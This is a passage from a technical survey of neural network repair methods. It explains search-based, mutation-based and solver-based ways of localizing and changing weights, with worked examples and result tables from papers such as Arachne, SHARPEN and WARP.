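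Repair can instead alternate with verification. Suppose the only known failing input on the original segment is (1.95, 1.05). Lowering the h2-to-A weight from 2.5 to 2.15 corrects it, but a verifier would find that (2, 1) still fails. Repairing again with both inputs would bring the weight below 2, and the whole segment would then pass verification.

This procedure, known as counterexample-guided repair, may not always finish. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius et al., 2023) proves that it finishes for some simpler machine-learning models and that it can fail to finish in a general setting, but leaves the question open for neural networks. If the procedure finishes, the verifier's proof holds regardless of how the weights were selected. But a poor selection can prevent this, because there may be no values of the selected weights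 that satisfy the rule throughout the region.

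## How do search methods change the selected weights?

Localization selects the weights to change, and search methods find new values for them by trial. Each candidate patch is a vector with one number for each selected weight. The method puts these numbers into the network and runs it on failing and passing inputs. A fitness function turns the outcome into a single score, which helps determine which candidate to try next.

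In the example network, Arachne's original localization selected the weights from h2 to A and from h1 to B. If their new values are a and b, each candidate is a pair (a, b), and the unrepaired network is (2.5, 0.7). A candidate corrects the failing input and keeps both passing ones if:

b + 0.1 < a < 3b - 0.1

Networks of realistic size rarely allow such a simple formula, so a search has to discover good combinations from the scores alone.

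### Scoring a candidate

In the 2019 version of Arachne, Sohn and colleagues used this fitness function:

fitness = (N_patched + 1) / (Loss(I_neg) + 1) + (N_intact + 1) / (Loss(I_pos) + 1)

I_neg is the set of failing inputs, and I_pos is a sample of passing ones. N_patched is the number of failing inputs that the candidate corrects, and N_intact is the number of passing inputs that it still gets right. Dividing by the losses rewards a candidate for lowering the loss even before any predicted label changes. Adding 1 to each numerator lets the loss affect the score when a count is zero, and adding 1 to each denominator prevents division by zero.

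The 2023 revision scores each input separately. A correctly classified input scores 1, and a misclassified one scores 1 / (loss + 1). The fitness is the sum of the scores on passing inputs plus α times the sum on failing inputs, where α is normally 10. The table shows both fitness functions applied to the example, using the average loss for the 2019 version.

| Candidate (a, b) | Failing input corrected? | Passing inputs kept | 2019 fitness | Revised fitness |
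|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2.5, 0.7), unrepaired | No | 2 of 2 | 3.29 | 7.07 |
| (2.2, 0.7) | No | 2 of 2 | 3.32 | 7.56 |
| (1.9, 0.7) | Yes | 2 of 2 | 3.96 | 12 |
| (2.5, 0.9) | Yes | 2 of 2 | 4.08 | 12 |
| (0.5, 0.7) | Yes | 1 of 2 | 2.84 | 11.45 |

The candidate (2.2, 0.7) corrects no inputs, but it scores higher than the unrepaired network, which guides the search in a useful direction. If scoring counted only corrected inputs, the two would have equal scores.

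The 2019 function can also reward the search for reducing the loss on inputs the network already classifies correctly while ignoring the misclassified ones. In some experiments, Sohn and colleagues used one failing input and 200 passing ones, so the first term could not exceed 2, while the second could approach 201. If the average loss on the passing inputs fell from 0.20 to 0.18, the fitness would rise by 2.8, more than the search could gain by correcting the failing input. The revised function prevents this by scoring each correct answer 1, however confident the network is. Sohn and colleagues say they made the change for this reason.

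The drawback is that the result depends on a new setting, α. With α at 10, the last candidate in the table beats the unrepaired network, even though it fixes one wrong answer and breaks one correct one. With α at 1, the candidate would score 2.45 and lose to the unrepaired network, which would score 2.51. Sohn and colleagues lowered α to 2 for a gender classifier and to 1 for a tweet sentiment classifier, after finding by experiment that smaller values worked better there.

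A fitness function can only protect behaviour that it measures. A 2019 test on CIFAR-10 made 20 successive repair attempts, each checked against a sample of 200 passing inputs. Fifteen attempts succeeded without breaking any of the passing inputs in their samples, but accuracy on separate validation images fell from 72.3% to 70.0%. The revised version uses all available passing inputs during the search, which gives better protection but makes each candidate slower to score.

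### Swarms and differences

Particle swarm optimization, the search algorithm in the 2019 version, moves a group of candidates called particles through the space of possible values. A particle's position is its current vector of weights, and its velocity is the change it makes at each step. The algorithm remembers the best position each particle has visited (its personal best) and the best that any particle has visited (the global best). It then updates every particle as follows:

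new velocity = χ × (old velocity + r1 × (personal best - position) + r2 × (global best - position))

new position = position + new velocity

The old velocity keeps a particle moving in the same direction, and the other two terms pull it towards the best positions found so far. Arachne draws r1 and r2 at random between 0 and 4.1, separately for each weight. The constant χ, about 0.73 with these settings, damps the movement.

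Suppose a particle is at rest at (2.2, 0.7), which is also its personal best, and the global best is (1.9, 0.7). If r2 is 1 for the first weight, the velocity for that weight is 0.73 × (1.9 - 2.2) = -0.22. The particle moves to (1.98, 0.7), which corrects the failing input. If r2 is 4, the particle overshoots the global best and lands near (1.32, 0.7), which lets the swarm explore positions beyond the best one found so far.

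For the revised version, Sohn and colleagues switched to differential evolution, which has no velocities. For each candidate in the population, it picks three others at random, X1, X2 and X3, and combines them into a trial vector:

trial = X1 + F × (X2 - X3)

F is a random number between 0.5 and 1. If X1 is (2.1, 0.8), X2 is (1.9, 0.9), X3 is (2.3, 0.6) and F is 0.5, the new values are (1.9, 0.95). The algorithm uses each new value with a probability of 70% and otherwise keeps the existing candidate's value, but it always changes at least one weight. The resulting trial replaces the existing candidate only if its fitness is at least as high, so the best score in the population never falls. The steps get smaller as the candidates become more alike.

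Both versions of Arachne try to search near the trained values by drawing their starting values from the distribution of the layer's weights, but a particular weight's original value may be far from the layer's typical value. The four last-layer weights in the example average 0.875, so a typical starting candidate would be (0.875, 0.875). This candidate corrects the failing input but makes the output for (3, 0) wrong. The search therefore has to recover some correct behaviour as well as repair the error.

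Sohn and colleagues switched to differential evolution because it is reputed to be fast and accurate on continuous problems. They also changed the localization and the fitness function in the same revision, so it is unclear how much the new algorithm helped.

### Breeding altered networks

Genetic algorithms also keep a population of candidates, but they select the fitter ones, combine values from pairs of them (crossover) and change some values at random (mutation). *Repairing DNN Architecture* (2023) briefly describes GenMuNN, a repair method of this type. GenMuNN ranks weights by their effect on the network's predictions and uses the ranking to generate mutants (altered copies of the network). A genetic algorithm then evaluates the mutants and evolves them.

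Crossover works best when the values from each parent are useful independently, which is not always true of weights. Both (1.9, 0.7) and (2.5, 0.9) repair the example network. Taking the first value from one and the second from the other gives either (1.9, 0.9), which also works, or (2.5, 0.7), which are the unrepaired network's weights.

*Neural Network Repair With Shapley-Guided Search*, by Du, Zhang and colleagues, describes NSRepair, which uses a genetic algorithm that treats correcting the defect and preserving performance as separate goals instead of adding them together. This kind of search can keep a Pareto front of candidates, so the user can see the possible compromises before choosing one. With Arachne's α, the user has to decide how much a correction is worth before the search begins.

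### Learning how weights should move together

In the example, the values of a that repair the network depend on b. Raising b from 0.7 to 2 shifts the acceptable range for a from 0.8–2.0 to 2.1–5.9. A search that changes a and b independently will waste many trials on combinations that don't repair the network.

CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) is designed for such problems. It draws candidates from a normal distribution with three adjustable parts: a centre, an overall step size, and a covariance matrix, which records how strongly changes in each pair of weights go together. In SHARPEN, which selects neurons by comparing their Deep SHAP attributions, the search proceeds like this:

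1. Start with the centre at zero, meaning no change to any weight.
2. Draw a group of candidate changes from the distribution.
3. Apply each one to the network, score it and rank the group.
4. Move the centre towards the better candidates, and adjust the step size and covariance matrix so that similar changes become more likely.
5. Repeat until the allowed number of evaluations runs out, and keep the best candidate.

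In the example, the successful candidates would tend to pair higher values of a with higher values of b, so CMA-ES would learn to raise or lower both together. Particle swarm optimization keeps no record of such relationships and draws separate random numbers for each weight. Sun, Chen and colleagues give this ability to coordinate changes as a reason for choosing CMA-ES.

SHARPEN's score is a penalty, so lower is better. It is a weighted sum of four parts:

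- **Property violation:** how badly the network still misbehaves, relative to its misbehaviour before the repair.
- **Lost accuracy:** the fall in accuracy on harmless inputs. Gains in accuracy do not reduce this penalty below zero.
- **Activation distance:** the difference between the repaired network's activations on the problem inputs and the original network's activations on harmless ones.
- **Size of the change:** the sum of the squared changes to the weights.

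For backdoors, the first part combines accuracy on clean images, with a weight of 40, and the attack's success rate, with a weight of 5. Lost accuracy has a weight of 20, activation distance 1 and the size of the change 0.001, so the search does little to favor small changes for their own sake. The team varied these weights one at a time on a single network and found that the default values were always the best or close to it.

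### Why search needs a short list

Gradient descent, the usual way of training a network, can handle many weights because one backward pass computes a direction for each of them. A search method instead gives each candidate set of weight values a single score, which doesn't show which changes helped.

Both versions of Arachne use 100 candidates for at most 100 rounds, or about 10,000 evaluations. The clothing classifier in the revised study has 79,400 weights, so the search could not test each weight even once. Localization selects about eight weights, which allows more than 1,000 evaluations for each. Sohn and colleagues chose 100 candidates based on advice that this is enough for problems with fewer than 30 variables, and their localization mostly selected fewer than 30 weights.

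Random steps also become less efficient as the number of weights grows. If one particular direction would improve the network, a random step in a space of n weights typically moves only about 1/√n of its length in that direction. This is 35% for eight weights but 0.4% for 79,400. The rest of the step does not help the repair and may make correct answers wrong.

Another reason to keep the list of weights short when using CMA-ES is that its covariance matrix has an entry for every pair of weights. Counting each weight paired with itself, the matrix has 210 distinct entries for 20 weights and about 3.2 billion for 79,400. Sun, Chen and colleagues therefore credit localization with making CMA-ES feasible in SHARPEN.

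Search methods need a short list of weights to work on, but they can optimize quantities that gradient descent cannot use directly. For example, the number of correct answers that a repair makes wrong stays the same under most small changes to the weights and then jumps, so its derivative is usually zero.

### More neurons, similar run time

Sun, Chen and colleagues varied the number of top-ranked neurons that SHARPEN could change in one image classifier with a backdoor, a VGG13 network trained on CIFAR-10. Searching over fewer weights barely changed the run time. They also measured a combined score, the change in accuracy minus the change in the attack's success rate, which peaked at 20 neurons and then fell.

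The paper explains that a small selection misses neurons needed for the repair, while a large one adds unnecessary changes and makes the optimization harder. The run time stays about the same as the selection grows because most of it is spent running the network on the test inputs, and each candidate requires the same forward pass however many weights it changes. SHARPEN's repair times on different networks fit this explanation. The search took about 24 seconds on each of two networks with small images, but 169 seconds on a VGG16 network with images of 224 by 224 pixels.

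SHARPEN also has a fixed limit on the number of evaluations, so a harder problem can lead to a worse result rather than a longer search. Selecting fewer neurons may still save time if the search continues until it reaches a required quality, but this experiment did not test that. The best number of neurons may also differ for other networks and defects, and 20 neurons can involve far more than 20 weights.

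In another experiment, the team kept the selected neurons the same and replaced CMA-ES with RACOS, which samples candidates from boxes that it gradually shrinks around promising values. They used both algorithms to reduce unfairness in small networks trained on census and credit data.

| Data and protected attribute | Unfairness, CMA-ES | Unfairness, RACOS | Accuracy, CMA-ES | Accuracy, RACOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
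| Census, race | -90.80% | -93.51% | -2.37% | -4.80% |
| Census, gender | -57.14% | -97.22% | -0.28% | -3.33% |
| Census, age | -79.09% | -68.42% | -1.45% | -0.85% |
| Credit, gender | -73.83% | -80.33% | -3.06% | -2.04% |
| Credit, age | -89.40% | -97.51% | -2.04% | -4.08% |
| Average | -78.05% | -87.40% | -1.84% | -3.02% |

CMA-ES and RACOS both removed most of the unfairness, so the selected neurons can be repaired with either algorithm. Most of the difference between their averages comes from gender in the census data. Sun, Chen and colleagues prefer CMA-ES because it preserves more accuracy. However, RACOS does better on the combined score they use elsewhere in the paper, with 84.38 against 76.21 for CMA-ES. The choice depends on how much accuracy a user would give up for a fairer network.

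### Mutating weights to see which ones matter

Researchers also mutate trained networks to help locate faults, without intending to keep the altered versions. In software engineering, mutation analysis makes small deliberate changes to a program and checks whether its tests detect them. In a neural network, a component is suspicious if changing it corrects many failing tests and breaks few passing ones.

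Ghanbari, Thomas and colleagues (2023), in *Mutation-based Fault Localization of Deep Neural Networks*, apply this to trained networks with a tool called deepmufl. It has 79 kinds of mutation, such as halving a neuron's weights, adding 1 to them, replacing an activation function or deleting a layer. The tool runs each mutant on passing and failing inputs and ranks the layers. One of its formulas, MUSE, averages the following over all the mutants of a layer:

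share of failing inputs corrected - α × share of passing inputs broken

Here α balances the two shares and is unrelated to Arachne's α. With MUSE, deepmufl ranked a faulty layer first in 53 of 109 faulty models from the programming forum Stack Overflow, compared with 30 detected by the best of four existing tools. Formulas that counted any change in the output, including changes from one wrong answer to another, found only 26 or 37. Using a random half of the mutants halved the localization time, and MUSE still found 49 faults.

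These faults were mistakes in the design of the models, mostly unsuitable activation functions, rather than poor values for individual weights. Ghanbari and colleagues say that deepmufl is not meant to repair a model. Even if a mutation reveals the right correction, the developer still has to retrain the network from scratch. The mutations only need to disturb the network in a repeatable way, so the tool avoids the random changes that a repair search depends on.

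In the example network, halving the weight from h2 to A corrects the failing input and keeps both passing inputs correct, so this test mutation is already a repair. Halving the weight from h1 to B does not correct the failing input, but doubling it does. A tool that only halved weights would miss this weight. These are the only two of the four last-layer weights for which halving or doubling corrects the error, and Arachne's original localization selects the same two.

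Other tools mutate trained weights to assess a set of test inputs, and they differ in how drastically they change the weights. *On Accelerating Deep Neural Network Mutation Analysis by Neuron and Mutant Clustering* (2025) describes a tool that can change the weights of a neuron or a group of neurons by a set fraction (10% by default), set them to zero, or reverse their signs. *MuFF* (2025) criticizes zeroing weights and reversing their signs as likely to cause unexpectedly drastic changes. It instead multiplies selected weights by 1 - λ, where λ controls the strength of the mutation, so the weights shrink without changing sign. Shrinking alone would work poorly for localization in the example, because it could never show that the weight from h1 to B needs to rise.

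## Which layer should be repaired, and how large is the resulting problem?

Search methods need a short list of weights because each trial returns only one score. A solver takes the requirements as a set of inequalities and calculates weights that satisfy them, so it can handle thousands of weights at once. These weights must usually all belong to the same layer, so choosing the layer is the main localization decision for solver-based methods.

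### Why solvers keep to one layer

On the failing input (2, 1), the example network's last layer receives h1 = 3 and h2 = 1, whatever its own weights are. A leads by 0.5, so B catches up if:

3 × (change in h1 to B - change in h1 to A) + (change in h2 to B - change in h2 to A) ≥ 0.5

The unknown changes are only multiplied by known numbers and added up, which makes this a linear constraint. The two passing inputs each add another. Finding the smallest change that satisfies a list of linear constraints is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves efficiently. The software can also prove that no solution exists. (At exactly 0.5 the two scores tie, so in practice the constraint includes a small margin.)

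Changing two layers at once makes the constraints nonlinear. Suppose the weight from x1 to h1 rises by e and the weight from h1 to B rises by d. On the input (2, 1), h1 then contributes (0.7 + d) × (3 + 2e) to B, which expands to 2.1 + 3d + 1.4e + 2de. The last term is nonlinear because it multiplies two unknowns. Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest repairing several layers either by using a harder type of optimization that allows such products or by solving a linear program for one layer after another.

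Even when a repair changes only one layer, the outputs may not be linear in the changes if that layer is not the last, because its neurons can switch on or off. For example, lowering the weight from x1 to h2 steadily reduces h2 on (2, 1) until the weight reaches 0.5, where h2 switches off and lowering the weight further has no effect. Sotoudeh and Thakur solve this problem with the two copies of the weights that they also use for repairs over whole regions. One copy fixes which neurons are on, and the repair edits the other. They prove that the outputs are then exactly linear in the changes to any one layer of the edited copy. For a specification that lists individual inputs, this works with any common activation function, not just ReLU.

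Another option is to keep an ordinary network and add constraints that prevent neurons from switching between on and off for the listed inputs. In the example, the sum inside h2 would have to stay positive for (2, 1). The constraints keep the problem linear but rule out repairs that work by switching a neuron off.

Without a technique like this, repairing even one inner layer is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. Sotoudeh and Thakur report that an earlier exact method, by Goldberger and colleagues, could repair only 3 inputs of an ACAS Xu network in a few days. Sotoudeh and Thakur's method handled more than 150,000 corner points in the same network in under thirty seconds.

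### Variables, constraints and the size of the edit

A linear program has one variable for each weight that may change. Allowing fewer weights to change makes the program smaller, but each may have to change more. The table shows how small the largest change to any one weight can be when the repair must fix the example and keep both passing inputs correct.

| Weights that may change | Variables | Smallest maximum change |
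|---|---|---|
| All four in the last layer | 4 | 0.0625 |
| h1 to A and h1 to B | 2 | 0.083 |
| h2 to A and h2 to B | 2 | 0.25 |
| h2 to A only | 1 | 0.5 |
| All four in the first layer | 4 | 0.0575 |

If the repair can change all four last-layer weights, changing each by 0.0625 closes the gap, because 3 × 0.125 + 0.125 = 0.5. If it can change only the two weights leading out of h2, each has to change four times as much. The two leading out of h1 would need to change only a third as much as those out of h2, because h1 is three times as active on the failing input.

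The way the edit's size is measured also affects which weights change. Minimizing the largest change spreads the edit over all the available weights, while minimizing the sum of the changes concentrates it on the weights that most affect the output, here one of the weights leading out of h1, which changes by 0.167. Sotoudeh and Thakur's method supports both measures. Minimizing the sum is a kind of localization within the layer, since there is always a smallest solution that changes no more weights than there are constraints.

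Comparing edit sizes between layers means little, even though the first layer appears to need the smallest edit. Rescaling the incoming and outgoing weights by a factor of ten, which also distorts BIRDNN's scores, would raise the first layer's edit size to 0.575 and lower the last layer's to 0.00625 without changing any of the network's answers. So a proof that an edit is the smallest possible for its layer is not a reason to prefer that layer.

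Sometimes no change to a layer's weights can produce the required outputs. The inputs (1, 2) and (0, 3) both produce h1 = 3 and h2 = 0, so the last layer must give them the same output. If (0, 3) had to be A while (1, 2) stayed B, a solver would find no repair in the last layer. The first layer still receives two different inputs. In Sotoudeh and Thakur's two-copy design, changing the values of h1 to 2 x1 - 0.5 x2 and h2 to x1 - 1.2 x2 gives the right answer on both, as well as on (2, 1) and (3, 0).

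In a classifier, the correct label has to beat every other label, so the size of the program follows from a simple count:

- variables = number of weights in the chosen layer
- constraints = number of inputs × (number of labels - 1)

Repairing the last layer involves one variable for each pair of a label and an activation the layer receives, plus one per label if the layer's constants may change too. Inner layers often have many more variables. Convolutional layers are an exception because they reuse the same small filters across the image, so their number of weights does not grow with the image.

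### Results for each layer

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested their method on three networks and tried more than one layer in each. The largest was SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 parameters, which they reduced to nine labels. It was 93.6% accurate on ordinary photographs but only 18.6% accurate on a set of 752 unusually difficult ones. They repaired each of its ten convolutional or fully connected layers separately, using between 100 and 752 of the difficult images. With all 752 images, the program has 752 × 8 = 6,016 constraints.

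The table gives the percentage points of accuracy that the repaired network lost on ordinary photographs.

| Difficult images | Layers with a repair | Loss, best layer | Loss, worst layer | Loss, fastest layer to repair | Time, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 of 10 | 3.6 | 39.0 | 39.0 | 1 min 39 s |
| 200 | 10 of 10 | 1.1 | 40.8 | 31.4 | 2 min 51 s |
| 400 | 10 of 10 | 5.1 | 51.4 | 45.0 | 4 min 45 s |
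| 752 | 7 of 10 | 5.3 | 58.8 | 58.8 | 8 min 28 s |

Every successful repair classified all its listed images correctly and was the smallest possible for its layer, but the side effects differed by a factor of ten or more. Repairing a late layer consistently did less damage than repairing an early one. Using a solver on a badly chosen layer did far more harm than fine-tuning all the weights without localization, which caused a loss of 8.2 to 15.4 points.

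The fastest layer to repair was the worst or among the more harmful ones, so speed would have been a poor basis for choosing. The team chose the best layer after seeing the results on the same 500 or so photographs that they used to report the loss. Someone who has to choose in advance could try every layer and compare the results on separate images. Trying all ten layers with 752 difficult images took 4 hours and 10 minutes in sequence, or 1 hour and 26 minutes in parallel.

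With 752 images, two of the layers had no solution and the solver ran out of time on another. Adding images adds constraints without adding variables, so a layer that works for 400 images may fail for 752.

The second network classified handwritten digits and was only 20% accurate on foggy versions of them. Its specification covered whole regions, requiring every mixture of a clean digit and its foggy version to keep the right label. For 100 digits, this produced 16,024 corner points and therefore about 144,000 constraints. The team repaired the last layer (layer 3) and the layer before it.

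| Layer | Weights (approximate) | Time | Accuracy gained on other foggy digits | Accuracy lost on clean digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 10 min 56 s | 42.9 points | 2.4 points |
| 3 (last) | 1,000 | 18 s | 46.0 points | 5.9 points |

The solver itself took 624 seconds with ten times as many variables, compared with 13 seconds for the smaller problem, or 48 times as long. Repairing layer 2, the larger problem, did less than half as much damage to the clean digits, and it did less damage with all four numbers of digits that the team tried. The team did not repair the first layer, which takes 784 pixels as input and so has about 78,400 weights.

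On the third network, N2,9 from ACAS Xu, only the last layer had a solution. The repair took 21 seconds, corrected 94.69% of 5,466 violations outside the specification and broke none of 5,466 correct answers. BIRDNN's search succeeded from any layer of the same network, but a search can leave a few violations, while a linear program fails if even one constraint cannot be satisfied.

The failure of the other layers also depended partly on how the team wrote the specification. The original safety rule accepts either of two manoeuvres, but a linear program cannot express an either-or condition. So for each corner point, the team required whichever manoeuvre had the higher score before the repair. Repairing an inner layer might therefore satisfy the original rule even though it cannot satisfy this stricter version.

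A late layer was best for the photographs, the second-to-last layer did less damage on the digits, and only the last layer worked for collision avoidance. These results do not support a fixed rule such as "always repair the last layer". Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest starting with late layers for ImageNet classifiers, and otherwise leave the choice of layer to future research.

### The last layer or the one before it

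Solver methods for transformers have mostly repaired the last layer. PRoViT (Nawas and colleagues, 2024), a method for transformers that classify images, combines fine-tuning with a solver applied to that layer. The last layer is convenient because its constraints are linear in an ordinary network, and it is small when there are few labels.

Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *WARP* that the last layer leaves too little room for repair as the list of texts to fix grows. They repair BERT and DistilBERT, two transformers that turn a text into 768 numbers before classifying it. With two labels, the last layer has 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights. Their method, WARP, instead repairs the fully connected layer just before it, which has 768 × 768 = 589,824 weights.

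An activation function stands between that layer and the scores, so the effect of a change is only approximately linear. WARP deals with this by repeating the calculation:

1. For each text, compute the gap, which is the correct label's score minus the highest other score, and use derivatives to estimate how changes to the layer would affect it.
2. Solve for the smallest change that should raise the gap to at least 1.0 on every failing text and keep it at 0.3 or more on a sample of passing texts.
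3. Apply the change and calculate the true gaps.
4. Stop if every failing text has reached 1.0. Otherwise start again from the new weights.

The solver minimizes the sum of the squared changes, so the problem is a quadratic program rather than a linear one. In a given round, the solution may miss the target on a failing text and incur a penalty, but it must meet the requirements for passing texts. Four to six rounds were enough in the experiments.

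By default, WARP limits the edit to two patterns of change across the layer's 768 neurons, taken from the layer's current weights. The solver chooses 768 numbers for each pattern, which reduces the problem from 589,824 variables to 2 × 768 = 1,536, the same as the number of weights in the last layer. Hsu and colleagues report 3,072, but that is the size of the adapter in the fine-tuning method they use for comparison, and their own definition of the edit gives half as many.

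Therefore, this layer's position might explain any advantage it has over the last one, but its number of variables cannot. With two labels, the answer depends only on the difference between their scores, so the last layer's 1,536 weights provide only 768 independent adjustments. Likewise, the example network's four last-layer weights enter its constraint only as two differences. In the layer before, the activation function can make the same change affect different texts differently, so more of the 1,536 variables may be useful.

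It is also unclear whether the last layer has too few adjustable weights for the repairs. If no text's activations are a combination of the others', 768 adjustments are enough to satisfy any 768 constraints. The repairs involved only about 250 texts on RTE, which tests whether one text follows from another, but more than 900 on SST-2, which tests whether a film review is positive. Even with more than 900 texts, a solution may exist, since one change can satisfy many constraints at once. Hsu and colleagues did not include last-layer repair in their comparisons, so their results show that the layer before it can be repaired, but not that it is the better choice.

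They did compare WARP with LoRA applied to the same layer. LoRA is a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to existing weights. In all four tests, WARP corrected every failing text and kept every sampled passing text correct. The table shows the other results.

| Task and model | Failing texts corrected, LoRA | Accuracy on unseen attacks, WARP | Accuracy on unseen attacks, LoRA | General accuracy, WARP | General accuracy, LoRA |
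|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, DistilBERT | 75.9% | 69.0% | 56.7% | 91.4% | 97.5% |
| SST-2, BERT | 91.9% | 64.7% | 60.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% |
| RTE, DistilBERT | 62.7% | 44.1% | 32.3% | 83.8% | 97.0% |
| RTE, BERT | 45.5% | 47.9% | 40.6% | 86.2% | 99.0% |

WARP did better on the failing texts and on unseen attacks (other texts altered to mislead the network), while LoRA did much less damage to ordinary answers. Both methods changed the same layer, so these differences come from how they changed it, not from localization.

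The size of the calculation had surprisingly little effect on accuracy. Hsu and colleagues varied the number of patterns from 1 to 32, which raised the number of unknowns from 768 to 24,576. For DistilBERT on SST-2, accuracy on unseen attacks stayed between 68.0% and 69.0%, while the time rose from about half a minute to 16 minutes. For BERT on RTE, the solver found no solution with one pattern. With eight patterns, accuracy rose from 47.9% to 50.3% on unseen attacks and from 86.2% to 88.6% on ordinary texts, although the paper says BERT's results get worse with more than two. A repair evidently needs enough unknowns to satisfy its constraints, but adding many more had no consistent benefit.

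The number of constraints mattered much more. When Hsu and colleagues dropped the passing texts from the DistilBERT repair on SST-2, general accuracy fell to 0.8%. It rose to 79.8% with 200 passing texts, 91.4% with 800 and 95.8% with 2,400. Over the same range, accuracy on unseen attacks fell from 79.5% to 64.3%. Confining an edit to a single layer does not protect the network's other behaviour if the program has no constraints representing that behaviour.

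A layer may also have too little influence on the answer for any reasonable edit to work. This was a problem in BERT, whose chosen layer had barely changed when the model was trained for these tasks. Hsu and colleagues first fine-tune the layer and the classification layer after it for up to 30 steps, and keep the version in which the permitted edits affect the answer most. This preparation uses only eight examples and can change all 592,130 parameters in the two layers. The full procedure is therefore much less localized than the solver's step alone, which has 1,536 unknowns.

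### Larger units, and repairs without new weights

The unit of repair can also be larger than a layer. *ArchRepair* first locates a block, a group of layers within the network, and then changes both the block's structure and its weights. The simple linear program no longer applies, because several layers change together and the number of variables is not fixed. The paper reports better repairs than six existing techniques, and a good compromise between accuracy and time compared with repairing neurons, single layers or the whole network. But some of the improvement may come from changing the structure, which most other repair methods do not attempt, rather than from choosing a block.

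*DeepProv* (Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues, 2025) alters activations and leaves the network's structure and weights unchanged. It records the network's activity on each input as a graph, with neurons as nodes and weights as the connections between them. A second neural network then identifies the nodes and connections that distinguish the graphs of normal inputs from those of adversarial ones. DeepProv generates possible repairs, such as switching off a neuron, and tests whether each makes the network more accurate under attack without disrupting its normal function.

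In tests on image classifiers and malware detectors, repairing just one layer improved accuracy on adversarial inputs by about 55% on average. In some cases, switching off a single neuron improved it by 20%. But a user cannot tell from an average across models and attacks which layer to repair, and a neuron worth switching off may not be the best one to give new weights.

Ben Hmida and colleagues also argue that repairs spread over several layers generalize better than repairs to one, and criticize earlier work for stopping at a single layer. Their approach makes it easier to combine layers because it tests each repair by running the network and so doesn't need linear constraints. Solvers are restricted to one layer for mathematical convenience, and there is no particular reason to expect an error to be confined to one layer.

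### Testing a rule for choosing layers

Changing only some layers is also familiar from fine-tuning. In 2022, Lee and colleagues showed that "surgical fine-tuning", which retrains a subset of layers, can match or outperform retraining the whole network when the data change. Their result raises the question of how to choose the subset.

One way to choose which layers to repair is to compute the loss on the misclassified inputs, measure the size of its gradient in each layer and retrain the layers with the largest gradients. Pasichnyk (2026) tested this rule in the preprint *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule*, using a ResNet-18 image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. In an earlier version, he claimed that the rule finds the right layers to repair, but he withdrew that claim in the current version because he had since tested all the alternatives.

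Pasichnyk divided the network into seven groups of layers: the first convolution (conv1), the normalization step after it (bn1), four large blocks (layer1 to layer4) and the final classification layer (fc). The gradient was largest in layer3, conv1 and layer2. He retrained each of the 35 possible combinations of three groups for 30 epochs, starting from the same trained network. Before retraining, the network made 453 errors on 10,000 test images.

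| Groups retrained | Net reduction in errors | Rank out of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| layer3, conv1, bn1 | 18 | 1st |
| layer3, layer4, bn1 | 15 | 2nd |
| layer2, conv1, bn1 | 14 | 3rd |
| layer3, conv1, layer2 (largest gradients) | 7 | 11th |
| layer4, layer1, fc | -20 | 35th |

A random choice would place 11th or better 31% of the time. The three best combinations all include bn1, which had the second-smallest gradient. But the 15 combinations that included layer3, the group with the largest gradient, removed 6.2 errors on average, while the other 20 added 1.4. The worst results came from combinations of low-ranked groups, especially layer4 and fc. Pasichnyk concludes that the gradient is more useful for identifying layers to avoid than for finding the best ones to retrain.

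The evidence for either conclusion is thin because all 35 results come from one trained network. With so few combinations, the one selected using the gradient would have had to rank first to pass the usual 5% test, since second place corresponds to 5.7%. It reduced errors by a net 7, compared with an average of about 2 across all 35. The experiment shows that the rule does not reliably find the best combination, but it cannot rule out a moderate advantage over chance.

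The differences are also small, with the 35 results spanning 38 images out of 10,000 from best to worst. Repeating the gradient-selected combination on the same network gave 7 and 8 fewer errors, which suggests little random variation. But the combination of bn1, layer2 and layer3 removed 22 errors in an earlier experiment and only 9 in this one. Pasichnyk takes this as a sign that differences of this size largely reflect variation between runs. If so, the exact order of the combinations could easily change in a repeat.

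The seven groups also differ greatly in size. In a standard ResNet-18, layer4 contains about three quarters of all the weights, while bn1 has only 128 trainable parameters. Retraining layer4 may be riskier simply because so much of the network can change. If so, the gradient's indication against retraining layer4 is weaker evidence that the gradient is useful for choosing a layer.

Pasichnyk also applied the rule to a second ResNet-18, which was trained with a different algorithm and made 647 errors. The rule selected the same three groups. He argues that the gradient reflects the network's architecture more than its training. If so, the rule might select the same layers whatever errors the network made, which would make it less useful for locating a particular fault. Comparing the gradients on misclassified images with those on correctly classified ones, as Arachne's revised version does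 for individual weights, would help to show whether the gradient depends on the errors or mainly on the architecture.

In this experiment, Pasichnyk retrained the selected layers on general data instead of requiring particular answers on the failing images, as a solver does. The layers chosen by gradient could do better or worse when a linear program has to correct every listed input. Sotoudeh and Thakur's results for SqueezeNet suggest that the choice of layer matters more for that kind of repair. Their loss of accuracy ranged from about 5 points to almost 59, while all 35 of Pasichnyk's combinations stayed within about 0.2 points of the original accuracy.

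## How does localization work in transformers?

WARP and PRoViT each repair one layer of a transformer, chosen in advance. A transformer has many layers, arranged in repeated blocks, so other researchers have tried to use measurements to choose which block, neurons or individual weights to change.

### Inside a transformer block

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words in a text and small patches in an image. It represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block has two parts. Attention combines information from different tokens, so a word's vector can reflect the words around it. The feed-forward part then processes each token separately using two weight matrices.

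In a standard image transformer, the first matrix turns a vector of 768 numbers into 3,072 activations, and the second turns these back into 768 numbers. Together the two matrices have 2 × 768 × 3,072 weights, about 4.7 million. Both parts of the block add their results to the token's vector instead of replacing it, so later blocks receive the sum of everything earlier blocks added.

The feed-forward part has the same form as the example network, with inputs, one layer of neurons and outputs, so scores designed for ordinary networks apply to it with little change.

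### RepTran's neuron score

Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *REPTRAN*, extend Arachne to the feed-forward part. Their method, RepTran, still uses gradient loss and forward impact, but multiplies both by a score for the neuron that the weight connects to:

neuron score = |C_passing - C_failing| × mean activation on failing inputs

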